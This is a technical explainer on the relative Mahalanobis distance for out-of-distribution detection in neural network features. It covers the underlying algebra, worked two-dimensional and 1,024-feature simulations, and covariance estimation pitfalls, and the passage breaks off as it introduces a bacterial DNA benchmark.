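# Relative Mahalanobis distance: subtracting a background Gaussian to detect near-distribution novelty

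## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features

The relative Mahalanobis distance is a score for detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes a neural network learned in training. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and inputs of the kind the network was trained on in-distribution. For a network that sorts photographs of animals into ten species, a photograph of a car is OOD. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed the score in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* as a correction to an older score, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from the nearest known class.

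### Confident answers on inputs from no class

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, which leaves none for anything else. They also depend only on the gaps between logits, so an input with logits of −5, −8 and −9 gets the same 93.6% even though its evidence for every class is weak. The exponential also magnifies small leads: a lead of three logits makes one class about twenty times as probable as another. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits,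 its average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%.

A network's confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by ever larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit, and the softmax probability of the corresponding class tends to 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, under the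 mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply directly to images. For unbounded inputs, though, it implies that no rule based only on the softmax output can detect the inputs in question. One alternative is to change the network, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does by adding an extra output class that dominates far from the data. Another is to base the rule on something other than the output.

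### Scores, thresholds and abstention

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector lets a trained classifier abstain on unfamiliar inputs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection on images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a detector by a scoring function S and a threshold λ. If S(x) is at least λ, the detector flags the input x as OOD, and a person or a backup system can take over. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. Operators seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come, but they can choose λ from familiar data alone, for instance as the value below which the scores of 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs fall.

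Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the standard baseline score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its top class. A low MSP suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The score works better than the 91% confidence on noise would suggest, because a detector only needs to rank familiar inputs above OOD ones. OOD inputs often get high confidence, but familiar inputs tend to get even higher confidence.

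Other detectors use the feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers from which a typical classifier's final layer computes the logits. Training pushes inputs of the same class towards similar vectors, so the classes form clusters. An input whose vector is far from every cluster is suspect, whatever its softmax probabilities are. Detecting such inputs requires a way to measure that distance.

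### The plain Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a feature averages 10 within a class, with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 16 is then three standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation were 6, the same value would be only one standard deviation away, which is not unusual. The squared distance, measured in standard deviations, is (z − μ)²/σ², where z is the value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation.

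With several independent features, one divides each squared gap by that feature's variance and adds up the results. Real features are correlated, so one first rotates the axes to line up with the cloud of data, and then divides and adds as before. The covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair, does both steps at once:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced the measure in 1936 to compare skulls. Because it divides by variance, a given difference from the class mean adds most to the distance along the directions in which the class varies least. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses this property to analyse how detectors based on the distance behave.

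Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned the distance into an OOD detector. One computes the mean feature vector μₖ of the training examples in each class k. One then subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations together. The score of a new feature vector z is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

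MD(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

We call this the plain distance below, and higher values mean the input is more unfamiliar. The formula takes the minimum because a familiar input has to resemble only one class. For example, a picture of a cat should be close to the other cats, but it can be any distance from the trucks.

Σ is a tied covariance, meaning all classes share one matrix. It is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, this differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. The whole-dataset covariance also includes the spread between class means. The relative distance later uses this difference.

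The simplest reason for tying the covariance across classes is a shortage of data. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, or 500 per class. If the feature vector has 1,000 entries, a covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct numbers to estimate. The 500 vectors in a class can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so the class's own matrix would have no inverse and the distance would be undefined. Pooling the classes allows one matrix to be estimated from all 50,000 images.

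Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason as well. Assume that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and the shared Σ. Up to a constant, the log density of z under class k is minus half the squared distance, which multiplies out to

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ

The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels in comparisons between classes. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to exactly a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians.

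Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix lead to a softmax classifier, but other distributions can too, so a softmax classifier doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. In experiments on three image datasets, assigning each test image to the nearest class mean gave about the same accuracy as the softmax layer. That is good evidence that the means and the shared matrix capture how the classes differ. It is weaker evidence about the outer edges of the clusters, where a detector has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Softmax cancels a term that grows as z moves away from all the class means, while the Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

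### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, have means (0, 0) and (6, 0), so they differ only along the first feature. Their tied covariance has a variance of 4 in the first feature, a variance of 0.25 in the second, and no correlation. For an input at (2, 0), the squared distance is 2²/4 = 1 to A and 4²/4 = 4 to B, so the plain distance is 1. For an input at (0, 2), the squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16 to A and 6²/4 + 16 = 25 to B, so the plain distance is 16. The MSP can be computed from the same distances with the Gaussian formula.

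| Input | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Plain distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 82% |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 16 | 99% |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

In two dimensions, 95% of the members of a Gaussian class have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99 from their mean, so 6 is a reasonable threshold. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean of A, but only (0, 2) exceeds the threshold, because the classes hardly vary in the second feature. The softmax classifier is more confident about (0, 2), giving one class a probability of 99% even though the input fits neither.

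MSP does better than the plain distance on the input (3, 0). Suppose this input comes from a class outside the training set whose members fall between A and B. The plain distance accepts it because it is only one and a half standard deviations from each mean, but MSP would flag it because its value there is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 16, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and fails only on 4 and 3, so the AUROC is 83%. Chance gives 50% and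 perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred AUROC to accuracy because a detector that never raises a flag is highly accurate whenever OOD inputs are rare.

A deployed detector has one threshold, but the AUROC averages over all of them, so papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. This is the share of the negative group that the detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the positive group correctly. Lee and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so theirs is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD ones. Swapping the groups leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95 substantially, so FPR95 values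 are comparable only between papers that use the same convention.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *RankOOD* (2025), MSP has a respectable-looking AUROC of 88.03% on one CIFAR-10 benchmark, but its FPR95 is 48.17%, so a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one group misclassifies nearly half of the other.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. The plain distance on the final features reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for MSP. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance also accepted 45% of the house numbers, and MSP accepted 68%. Adding a small perturbation to the input and combining weighted scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 99.14%. Zhang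 and colleagues list this work among those that tuned such settings on test samples, so the 93.92% result, which uses neither addition, is a safer estimate of how well the distance works by itself.

### Near and far

Far-OOD inputs differ plainly from the training data in both content and style, as house numbers do from photographs of cats and trucks. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but belong to other classes. The usual example is a network trained on CIFAR-100 that receives images from CIFAR-10. Both sets contain small photographs of everyday things, drawn from the same source, but CIFAR-100's classes include mammals, fish, flowers, trees and vehicles, while CIFAR-10's include birds, horses and ships.

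People also find the task hard. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. Their test was informal and easier than the network's, since they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Between these clear cases, benchmarks separate near-OOD from far-OOD differently. In an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training images only in content, and far-OOD sets also differ in style. It counts FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, as near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits because the backgrounds are alike. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures confusion, the average probability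 with which an ensemble of classifiers assigns the foreign images to each known class. That probability is below 0.1% for digits and clothing, so the paper classes the pair as far-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues use both kinds of criterion. For CIFAR, they sort the OOD sets by what the images show. For ImageNet, whose thousand varied classes make similarity hard to judge, they sort them by how badly existing detectors perform, so near-OOD inputs are harder to detect by definition. Inputs that look plainly different can also be hard to detect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on complex OOD images can fail on simple ones such as digits and textures.

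On CIFAR, where the near/far grouping does not depend on the scores, Ren and colleagues found that the plain Mahalanobis distance is highly effective on far-OOD inputs but often fails on near-OOD ones, which prompted their method. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the plain distance had an AUROC of 74.91%, below the 80.14% of the simpler MSP. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) attributes the general difficulty of near-OOD detection to the fact that near-OOD inputs activate the features that characterise known classes much as familiar inputs do, so a single summary of the whole feature vector barely separates them. Far-OOD inputs activate few of these features.

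The pattern has exceptions. Fort and colleagues raised the plain distance to about 96% on the same pair of datasets by fine-tuning a large pre-trained transformer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with convolutional networks, the plain distance trails MSP on both the near-OOD and far-OOD averages. Ren and colleagues traced the near-OOD failure to directions in feature space that all the classes share, and addressed it by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels.

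## The relative distance: formula, algebra and a simulated case

The subtraction that Ren and colleagues proposed does not change the network, the class means or the tied covariance. After the subtraction, an input ranks as unfamiliar only if it is farther from every class than its distance from the training data as a whole would explain.

### Formula and fitting

The background Gaussian has a mean μ₀, the average of all training feature vectors, and a covariance Σ₀, which describes how the vectors vary around that average. The squared distance to it is

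MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

and the relative distance is

RMD(z) = minₖ [MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)]

where MDₖ(z) is the squared distance from z to the mean of class k under the tied covariance Σ. Because MD₀(z) is the same for every class, it can move outside the minimum, and the relative distance is the plain distance minus MD₀(z). The subtraction never changes which class is nearest. It changes only how inputs rank against each other.

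Fitting begins as for the plain distance, with the class means μₖ and the tied covariance Σ. The relative distance adds three steps, which reuse the stored feature vectors:

1. Average all the training vectors, whatever their class, to get μ₀.
2. Subtract μ₀ from every vector and compute the covariance Σ₀ of these deviations.
3. Invert Σ₀ as well as Σ.

The procedure uses no OOD examples and has no settings to tune. Papers and software differ in the sign they give the score. Ren and colleagues negate the distance to get a confidence score, so high values mean familiar inputs. Here a higher relative distance always means a more unfamiliar input.

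MD₀ can also serve as a detector by itself. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) proposed this detector and called it the marginal Mahalanobis distance because it models the features without using class labels.

The squared distance from a training vector to its own class mean averages exactly D, the number of features, and so does its squared distance to μ₀. The difference therefore averages zero, or slightly less if the distance is taken to the nearest class instead of the true one. Familiar inputs have relative distances around zero regardless of the number of features, while their plain distances grow with it.

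The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the subtraction affects individual inputs. Classes A and B have means at (0, 0) and (6, 0), so the background mean is (3, 0). The background variance is 13 in the first feature, because the class means are far apart there, and 0.25 in the second, where the means are equal.

| Input | Plain distance | Squared distance to the background | Relative distance |
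|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

The relative distance ranks (3, 0), the input midway between the classes, highest. It ranks (0, 2) lowest, although that input had by far the highest plain distance. The score of (0, 2) equals that of the mean of class A, because moving along the second feature adds equally to the class and background distances. Whether this ranking is better depends on which kind of input a user needs to detect.

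### The score as a log-likelihood ratio

The logarithm of a Gaussian's density at z is minus half the squared distance to its mean, minus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, minus a constant that depends only on the number of features. The determinant, written |Σ|, measures the volume over which the Gaussian spreads. Let pₖ be the density of class k and p₀ the density of the background. Subtracting one log density from the other gives

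log pₖ(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ [MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)] + ½ (log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|)

The second term contains neither z nor k. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) write it out in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, while Ren and colleagues call the score equivalent to the largest log ratio over the classes. The two formulations rank inputs identically, because adding the same constant to every score changes neither their order nor the AUROC.

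The constant matters only if zero is used as the dividing line between class and background, so it can be ignored when the threshold is set from held-out familiar inputs. In the example, |Σ| is 1 and |Σ₀| is 3.25, so the class and background densities are equal at a relative distance of log 3.25, about 1.18. The input (2, 0), at 0.92, is slightly more likely under class A than under the background. The input (3, 0), at 2.25, is 1.7 times as likely under the background as under either class.

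The method uses a ratio because a density alone can mislead. An input can have a low density under every class because it belongs to none of them, or because it is unusual in some way unrelated to the classes. In the second case its density under the background is also low, so the ratio hardly changes. The 2021 method borrows this ratio from Ren and other colleagues, who used it in 2019 with generative models of raw inputs instead of Gaussians on features. Linderman and colleagues later connected the score to the odds that an input comes from an unseen class.

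### Why shared directions cancel

Both Gaussians come from the same feature vectors, and this ties their covariances together. The deviation of a training vector z in class k from the overall mean splits into two parts:

z − μ₀ = (z − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ₀)

Σ₀ averages the squares and products of the left side over the training set. The right side yields the same averages for each part, plus cross terms, and the cross terms vanish because the deviations z − μₖ add up to zero within each class. Hence

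Σ₀ = Σ + B

Here B is the between-class covariance, the covariance of the class means around μ₀ with each class weighted by its share of the data. In the example, the first feature has a within-class variance of 4 and a between-class variance of 9, for a total of 13. The second has 0.25 and 0, for a total of 0.25. The identity holds for any data, including non-Gaussian features and classes with different covariances, because Σ is the weighted average of the class covariances.

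B has variance in at most K − 1 directions. The weighted deviations of the K class means from μ₀ add up to zero, so any K − 1 of them determine the last one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) states the decomposition and this limit on the rank of B as the starting point for its analysis of detectors.

A change of coordinates makes the consequence visible. One first rotates and rescales the feature space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, with a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. A further rotation then lines the axes up with B, so that B becomes diagonal, with entries L₁, L₂ and so on. The second rotation leaves Σ alone, because the identity matrix looks the same from every angle. Neither step alters a Mahalanobis distance, since the covariances change along with the vectors. With the origin at μ₀, each coordinate now has a variance of 1 within classes and 1 + L overall,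 and the relative distance to a class is a sum with one term per coordinate:

(u − m)² − u²/(1 + L)

Here u is the input's coordinate, m is the class mean's coordinate, and the entry L is the weighted average of m² over the classes. If L is zero, then m = 0 for every class, the term becomes u² − u², and the coordinate contributes nothing to the score for any value of u.

At most K − 1 coordinates have an L above zero, so the relative distance depends on at most K − 1 class-separating directions in feature space, however many features the network has. The class means coincide in the remaining, shared directions, and an input can move along these without changing its score.

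The count depends on the network and the training set. Every network in the table was used in experiments by Kamoi and Kobayashi or by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), whose detector, *WDiscOOD*, splits the feature space in a similar way.

| Classifier | Features | Classes | Directions that can affect the score | Directions that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 9 | 503 |
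| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,049 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | 768 | 0 |

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) observes that, for squared distances to class means in general, the part of the distance outside the subspace of the class means is the same for every class. This part cancels in any comparison between classes but remains in the plain minimum distance, and subtracting MD₀ removes it.

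### The connection with linear discriminant analysis

The coordinates above come from linear discriminant analysis, a much older technique that looks for directions along which classes are far apart relative to their internal spread. Chen and colleagues write out its objective, the Fisher criterion, which is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along a direction. In these coordinates the within-class variance is 1, so L is the Fisher criterion of its axis. Linear discriminant analysis also assumes a tied covariance, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* notes.

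The per-coordinate formula appeared in speaker recognition research before the relative distance existed. Speaker recognition systems turn a recording into a vector and compare it with the vectors of known voices, so each speaker is a class. Wang (2020), in *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition*, studied the ratio between a vector's likelihood under one speaker and its likelihood under all possible speakers. For Gaussian speakers with a shared covariance, the logarithm of this ratio is −1/2 times the expression above, plus a constant, with the between-speaker variance in place of L. Wang also shows that discriminant analysis, without reducing the number of dimensions, can bring any model of this kind into diagonal form without changing the ratio.

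The limit of K − 1 follows from adding the rank of B to the formula. It does not appear in Wang's paper, which treats the supply of speakers as unlimited. Wang does prove that, if the model fits the data, a threshold on the ratio minimises the expected loss from errors in deciding whether a recording comes from a given speaker or from somebody else. The proof assumes that the other speaker comes from the same Gaussian population as the known speakers.

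For OOD detection, the corresponding assumption is that the means of unseen classes scatter in the same way as the means of the known ones. In a direction where all the known means coincide, the fitted distribution of class means has no variance, so every unseen class would share that mean too. A large deviation in that direction would then show that an input is unusual, but it would be equally likely for a known class or a new one, so the relative distance is right to discard it. The argument fails if novel inputs can deviate in directions where the known classes share a mean.

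### The lowest score lies beyond the class mean

One might expect the relative distance to be smallest at the mean of a class, as the plain distance is. Completing the square shows otherwise. For a coordinate with L above zero,

(u − m)² − u²/(1 + L) = [L/(1 + L)] · (u − m(1 + 1/L))² − m²/L

This is still a parabola in u, but its lowest point is at m(1 + 1/L), farther from the background mean than the class mean is. The minimum shifts because, just past the class mean, the squared distance to the class grows more slowly than the squared distance to the background. The score retains a fraction L/(1 + L) of the squared deviation.

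| L | Share of the squared deviation retained | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94% | 1.06 m |
| 1 | 50% | 2 m |
| 0.1 | 9% | 11 m |

When the class means are far apart relative to the spread within classes, the relative distance is lowest only slightly beyond the class mean and behaves much like the plain distance in that direction. When the means differ by less than the spread within classes, the relative distance is nearly flat and its lowest point is far outside the data. In the two-dimensional example, L is 9/4 = 2.25 for the first feature. The relative distance for class A is lowest at −1.33 on that feature, where it equals −1, compared with −0.69 at the class mean.

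The formula also implies that the score at a class mean is the negative of the squared distance from that mean to the background mean. For three equally common classes with means at −4, 0 and 4 in one coordinate, the scores are about −1.4 at the outer two means and 0 at the middle one. A typical member of a class near the centre of the data therefore ranks as slightly more unfamiliar than a typical member of a class at the edge.

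*Beyond the Class Subspace* discusses neural collapse, a limiting case in which training drives the spread within classes towards zero. L then grows without limit in the class-separating directions, the retained share approaches 100%, and the lowest point approaches the class mean. In the limit, the relative distance becomes the plain distance measured only in those K − 1 directions.

The matching softmax classifier also depends only on class-separating directions. However, it drops the squared term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, while the relative distance keeps the fraction L/(1 + L) of it in each direction. An input far beyond all the classes along a class-separating direction can therefore get a high relative distance even where the softmax classifier gives one class a probability near 1.

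### A simulation with 1,024 features

Ren and colleagues built an artificial case to show how the plain distance fails. Each input is a list of 1,024 independent numbers, used directly as the feature vector. The two classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first feature and 0 in the other 1,023, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every feature. OOD inputs have means of −3 or +3 in the first feature and match the training distribution in the rest. The researchers fitted the two Gaussians on 10,000 training inputs per class and tested on 200 familiar and 200 OOD inputs.

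The first feature alone separates the groups completely. An OOD mean is 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean. The plain distance still reached an AUROC of only 83.13%, while the relative distance reached 100%.

A short calculation reproduces the first figure. For a familiar input, every feature contributes the square of a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum over 1,024 features has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. For an OOD input, the shift of eight standard deviations in the first feature adds 8² = 64 to the mean and raises the variance of the sum to 2,304, which gives a standard deviation of 48.

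The two averages thus differ by 64. The difference between a random OOD score and a random familiar one has a standard deviation of √(2,048 + 2,304), about 66. The OOD input scores higher when this difference is positive, which happens about 83.4% of the time for a nearly normal variable with a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 66. With 200 inputs in each group, chance alone moves a measured AUROC by about two percentage points, so the published 83.13% is consistent with the calculation.

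The failure occurs because each shared feature adds random variation to both groups without, on average, widening the gap between them. By the same formula, the AUROC would be about 99.8% with 64 features in total and about 69% with 4,096, even though the informative feature is unchanged.

The relative distance removes the 1,023 shared features. After division by the standard deviation, the class means in the first feature are at −4 and +4, so L is 16. Near the positive class the score is

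(u − 4)² − u²/17

Familiar inputs have u near 4 and an average score of 0. OOD inputs on that side have u near 12 and an average score of about 56. An OOD input three standard deviations closer to the class than average, at u = 9, still scores 20, while a familiar input three standard deviations from its mean scores at most 9. The familiar input scores higher than the OOD input in fewer than one pair in a million.

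Ren and colleagues explain this result in two ways that do not quite agree. In the text, they say the log-likelihood ratio of OOD inputs is nearly zero because neither Gaussian fits them. Their histogram shows OOD inputs with clearly positive relative distances and familiar inputs around zero, and the algebra supports the histogram. An OOD input is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean but only 2.9 from the background mean, because the background is about four times as wide in that feature. Its log ratio averages about −27. The background fits the OOD inputs badly, but far better than either class does, and the detector works because of that difference.

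The same paper also reports a test on one-layer neural networks trained on this classification task, with their internal features in place of the raw numbers. Again, the relative distance separated the groups and the plain distance did not.

MSP would have done worse than either. For two Gaussian classes at −4 and +4, the difference between the logits is 8u, which is about 32 for familiar inputs and 96 for OOD ones. A softmax classifier is therefore more confident on the OOD inputs, and MSP would rank nearly every pair of familiar and OOD inputs the wrong way round. This result depends on where the OOD inputs lie. If they lay midway between the classes, both MSP and the relative distance would detect them.

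### The simulation reversed

The result depends on where the simulation places the OOD inputs. Suppose they instead have the same means as the known classes in the first feature, −1 for half of them and +1 for the other half, but lie at 5 instead of 0 in the second feature, 20 standard deviations away.

The plain distance of OOD inputs now increases by 20² = 400 on average. The combined standard deviation of the difference between an OOD and a familiar score is about 75, so the gap is more than five standard deviations and the AUROC is practically 100%. The change does not affect the relative distance, because the second feature is a shared direction and its contributions to the two distances cancel. The first feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the relative distance has an AUROC of 50%, and would even if the OOD inputs were 200 standard deviations away.

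| OOD inputs differ in | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| the class-separating feature, by 8 standard deviations | 83% | 100% |
| a shared feature, by 20 standard deviations | 100% | 50% |

The plain distance treats the two kinds of deviation alike, so a shift of eight standard deviations in the shared feature would also have given it 83%.

Experiments by Kamoi and Kobayashi show that real networks do produce OOD inputs of the second kind. They took the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ordered the directions of feature space by how much variance each explains. A simple classifier that used only the top nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, as accurate as one that used all 512. A classifier limited to the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, where guessing gives 10%, so those directions hold almost no information about the classes.

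The 503 directions carry a lot of information about novelty. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, the marginal distance computed from these directions alone had an AUROC of 93.94%. The full marginal distance had 93.92%, the same as the plain distance. The relative distance is the plain distance minus the marginal distance, so in this test it subtracted one detector from another that was equally good.

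Subtracting the background distance need not remove all ability to detect plainly different images. The plain distance restricted to its nine directions of highest variance still reached 88.09%, because house numbers also look unusual in directions that matter more for classification. These nine directions are not exactly the class-separating directions of the algebra, although with ten classes there are also nine of those. On benchmarks, the relative distance generally loses less on plainly different images than it did in the simulation.

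Chen and colleagues responded to the same fact by keeping both parts. *WDiscOOD* measures the distance to the nearest class mean in the class-separating subspace and the distance to the overall mean in the remainder, then adds the second, multiplied by a weight α, to the first. At α = 0, the score would depend only on class-separating directions, as the relative distance does. They set α to 5 for a ResNet-50 and to 1 for a vision transformer. On ImageNet, they found that the distance in the remainder alone detected OOD inputs better than other subspace methods and some scores based on the classifier's output. *WDiscOOD* requires choosing two settings, the weight and the number of directions to count as class-separating, while the relative distance has none.

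### What breaks exact cancellation

The cancellation depends on the identity Σ₀ = Σ + B, which practical choices such as regularisation can disturb. Covariance matrices estimated from many correlated features are often close to singular, so software adjusts them before inverting them. Adding the same small number to the diagonal of both matrices does no harm, because their difference is still B, but adjusting the two matrices differently disturbs the cancellation.

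Open-source libraries compute the covariance matrices differently. The code in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd* adds 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of the background matrix and leaves that matrix as a sum over the training inputs, without dividing by their number. Skipping the division does not affect the ranking as long as the class matrix is also left as a sum, since both distances then shrink by the same factor. The detectors library lets users choose among several estimators for the class covariance, some of which apply shrinkage, which pulls every variance towards the average. It always computes the background covariance with the ordinary formula.

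Even a small mismatch of this sort can decide the outcome. Suppose the class covariance comes out 10% too large in every shared direction. Each of these coordinates then contributes u²/1.1 − u², or about −0.09u², instead of zero. In the reversed simulation, a shift of 20 standard deviations lowers the relative distance by about 36, while the scores of familiar inputs vary by only about 4. The detector would rank the OOD input as more familiar than the training input in nearly every pair. An estimate 10% too small instead raises the OOD scores by about 44 and makes detection nearly perfect. The original simulation hardly changes in either case, because the gap there comes from the class-separating feature.

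Real shrinkage produces both errors because it raises the variances that are below average and lowers those above it. It therefore makes an input look more familiar if the input deviates along shared directions where the features normally vary little, and less familiar if it deviates along shared directions where they vary a lot.

The identity also fails when the background is fitted to other data. If the background has the same mean as the classes in some shared direction but s times their variance, a deviation of u class standard deviations contributes u² − u²/s. With s = 4, the score keeps three quarters of the squared deviation, so a shift of 20 standard deviations adds 300. If the background is narrower than the classes, the contribution is negative. Some work on text fits the background Gaussian to a broad outside corpus, which gives a score with the same formula as the relative distance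 but without the exact cancellation.

Deliberately mismatching the background and speaker models has helped in speaker recognition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Study on Decoupled Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, kept the background model and learned a separate scaling for each coordinate of the speakers' own Gaussians. They acknowledge that the background is no longer the theoretically correct normaliser, and they stopped training when performance peaked. On one set of recordings with 512 features per voice, the equal error rate fell from 6.86% to 5.82%. This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

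Rescaling all vectors to the same length, which makes the features more nearly Gaussian, removed most of the advantage. With 512 features, the matched model then had an error rate of 4.51%, against 4.29% for the other model. With 128 features the matched model did better, at 3.64% against 4.02%. Departing from the identity appears to help mainly when the Gaussian model fits poorly.

The remaining exception can arise without any departure from the recipe, when a network has fewer than K − 1 features. The class means can then differ in every direction, so deviations need not cancel in any of them. ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span up to 999 dimensions, more than the 768 features of the vision transformer in the table above. In each direction, the relative distance then keeps the share L/(1 + L) of a squared deviation. A shift of 20 standard deviations adds 400 to the plain distance, of which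 the relative distance keeps about 200 if L = 1 in that direction and about 36 if L = 0.1, though the choice of the nearest class changes these figures somewhat. The reduction is largest in the directions where the class means are closest together.

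## Bacterial DNA from unseen classes

Among the trained classifiers in the 2021 experiments, the subtraction helped most on short fragments of bacterial DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues built this test for their 2019 paper, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, to evaluate the likelihood ratio later used in the relative distance.

### Ten old genera and sixty new ones

A laboratory can look for an infection by sequencing the DNA in a patient's blood and using a classifier to assign each fragment to a bacterium. In 2019 Ren and colleagues cited estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from bacteria that nobody has described yet, so a deployed classifier could receive more fragments from unknown bacteria than from known ones. It would still assign every fragment to a known class, perhaps a dangerous one.

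The benchmark imitates this situation by using dates of discovery. The researchers downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and used genus, the taxonomic rank above species, as the class. Ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, are the in-distribution classes. Sixty genera first found between 2011 and 2016 are the OOD classes for tuning, and sixty found after 2016 are the OOD classes for testing. The in-distribution test fragments come from genomes of the ten in-distribution genera that became public after 2016, so no genome appears in both training and testing.

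The researchers cut every genome into fragments of 250 base pairs, a length that sequencing machines commonly produce, and drew 100,000 fragments per class. Each input is a string of 250 letters from A, C, G and T. This is a near-OOD task because the old and new genera are mixed together on the same evolutionary tree.

### Why the raw likelihood fails

The 2019 detector needs no class labels. It starts from a generative model, a recurrent network that processes a fragment one letter at a time and outputs a probability for each possible next letter. The log-likelihood of a whole fragment x is the sum over its positions:

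log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x₁ … x_{d−1})

A model trained only on the ten old genera should give fragments from other genera a lower likelihood. The difference was slight, and the AUROC was 62.6%.

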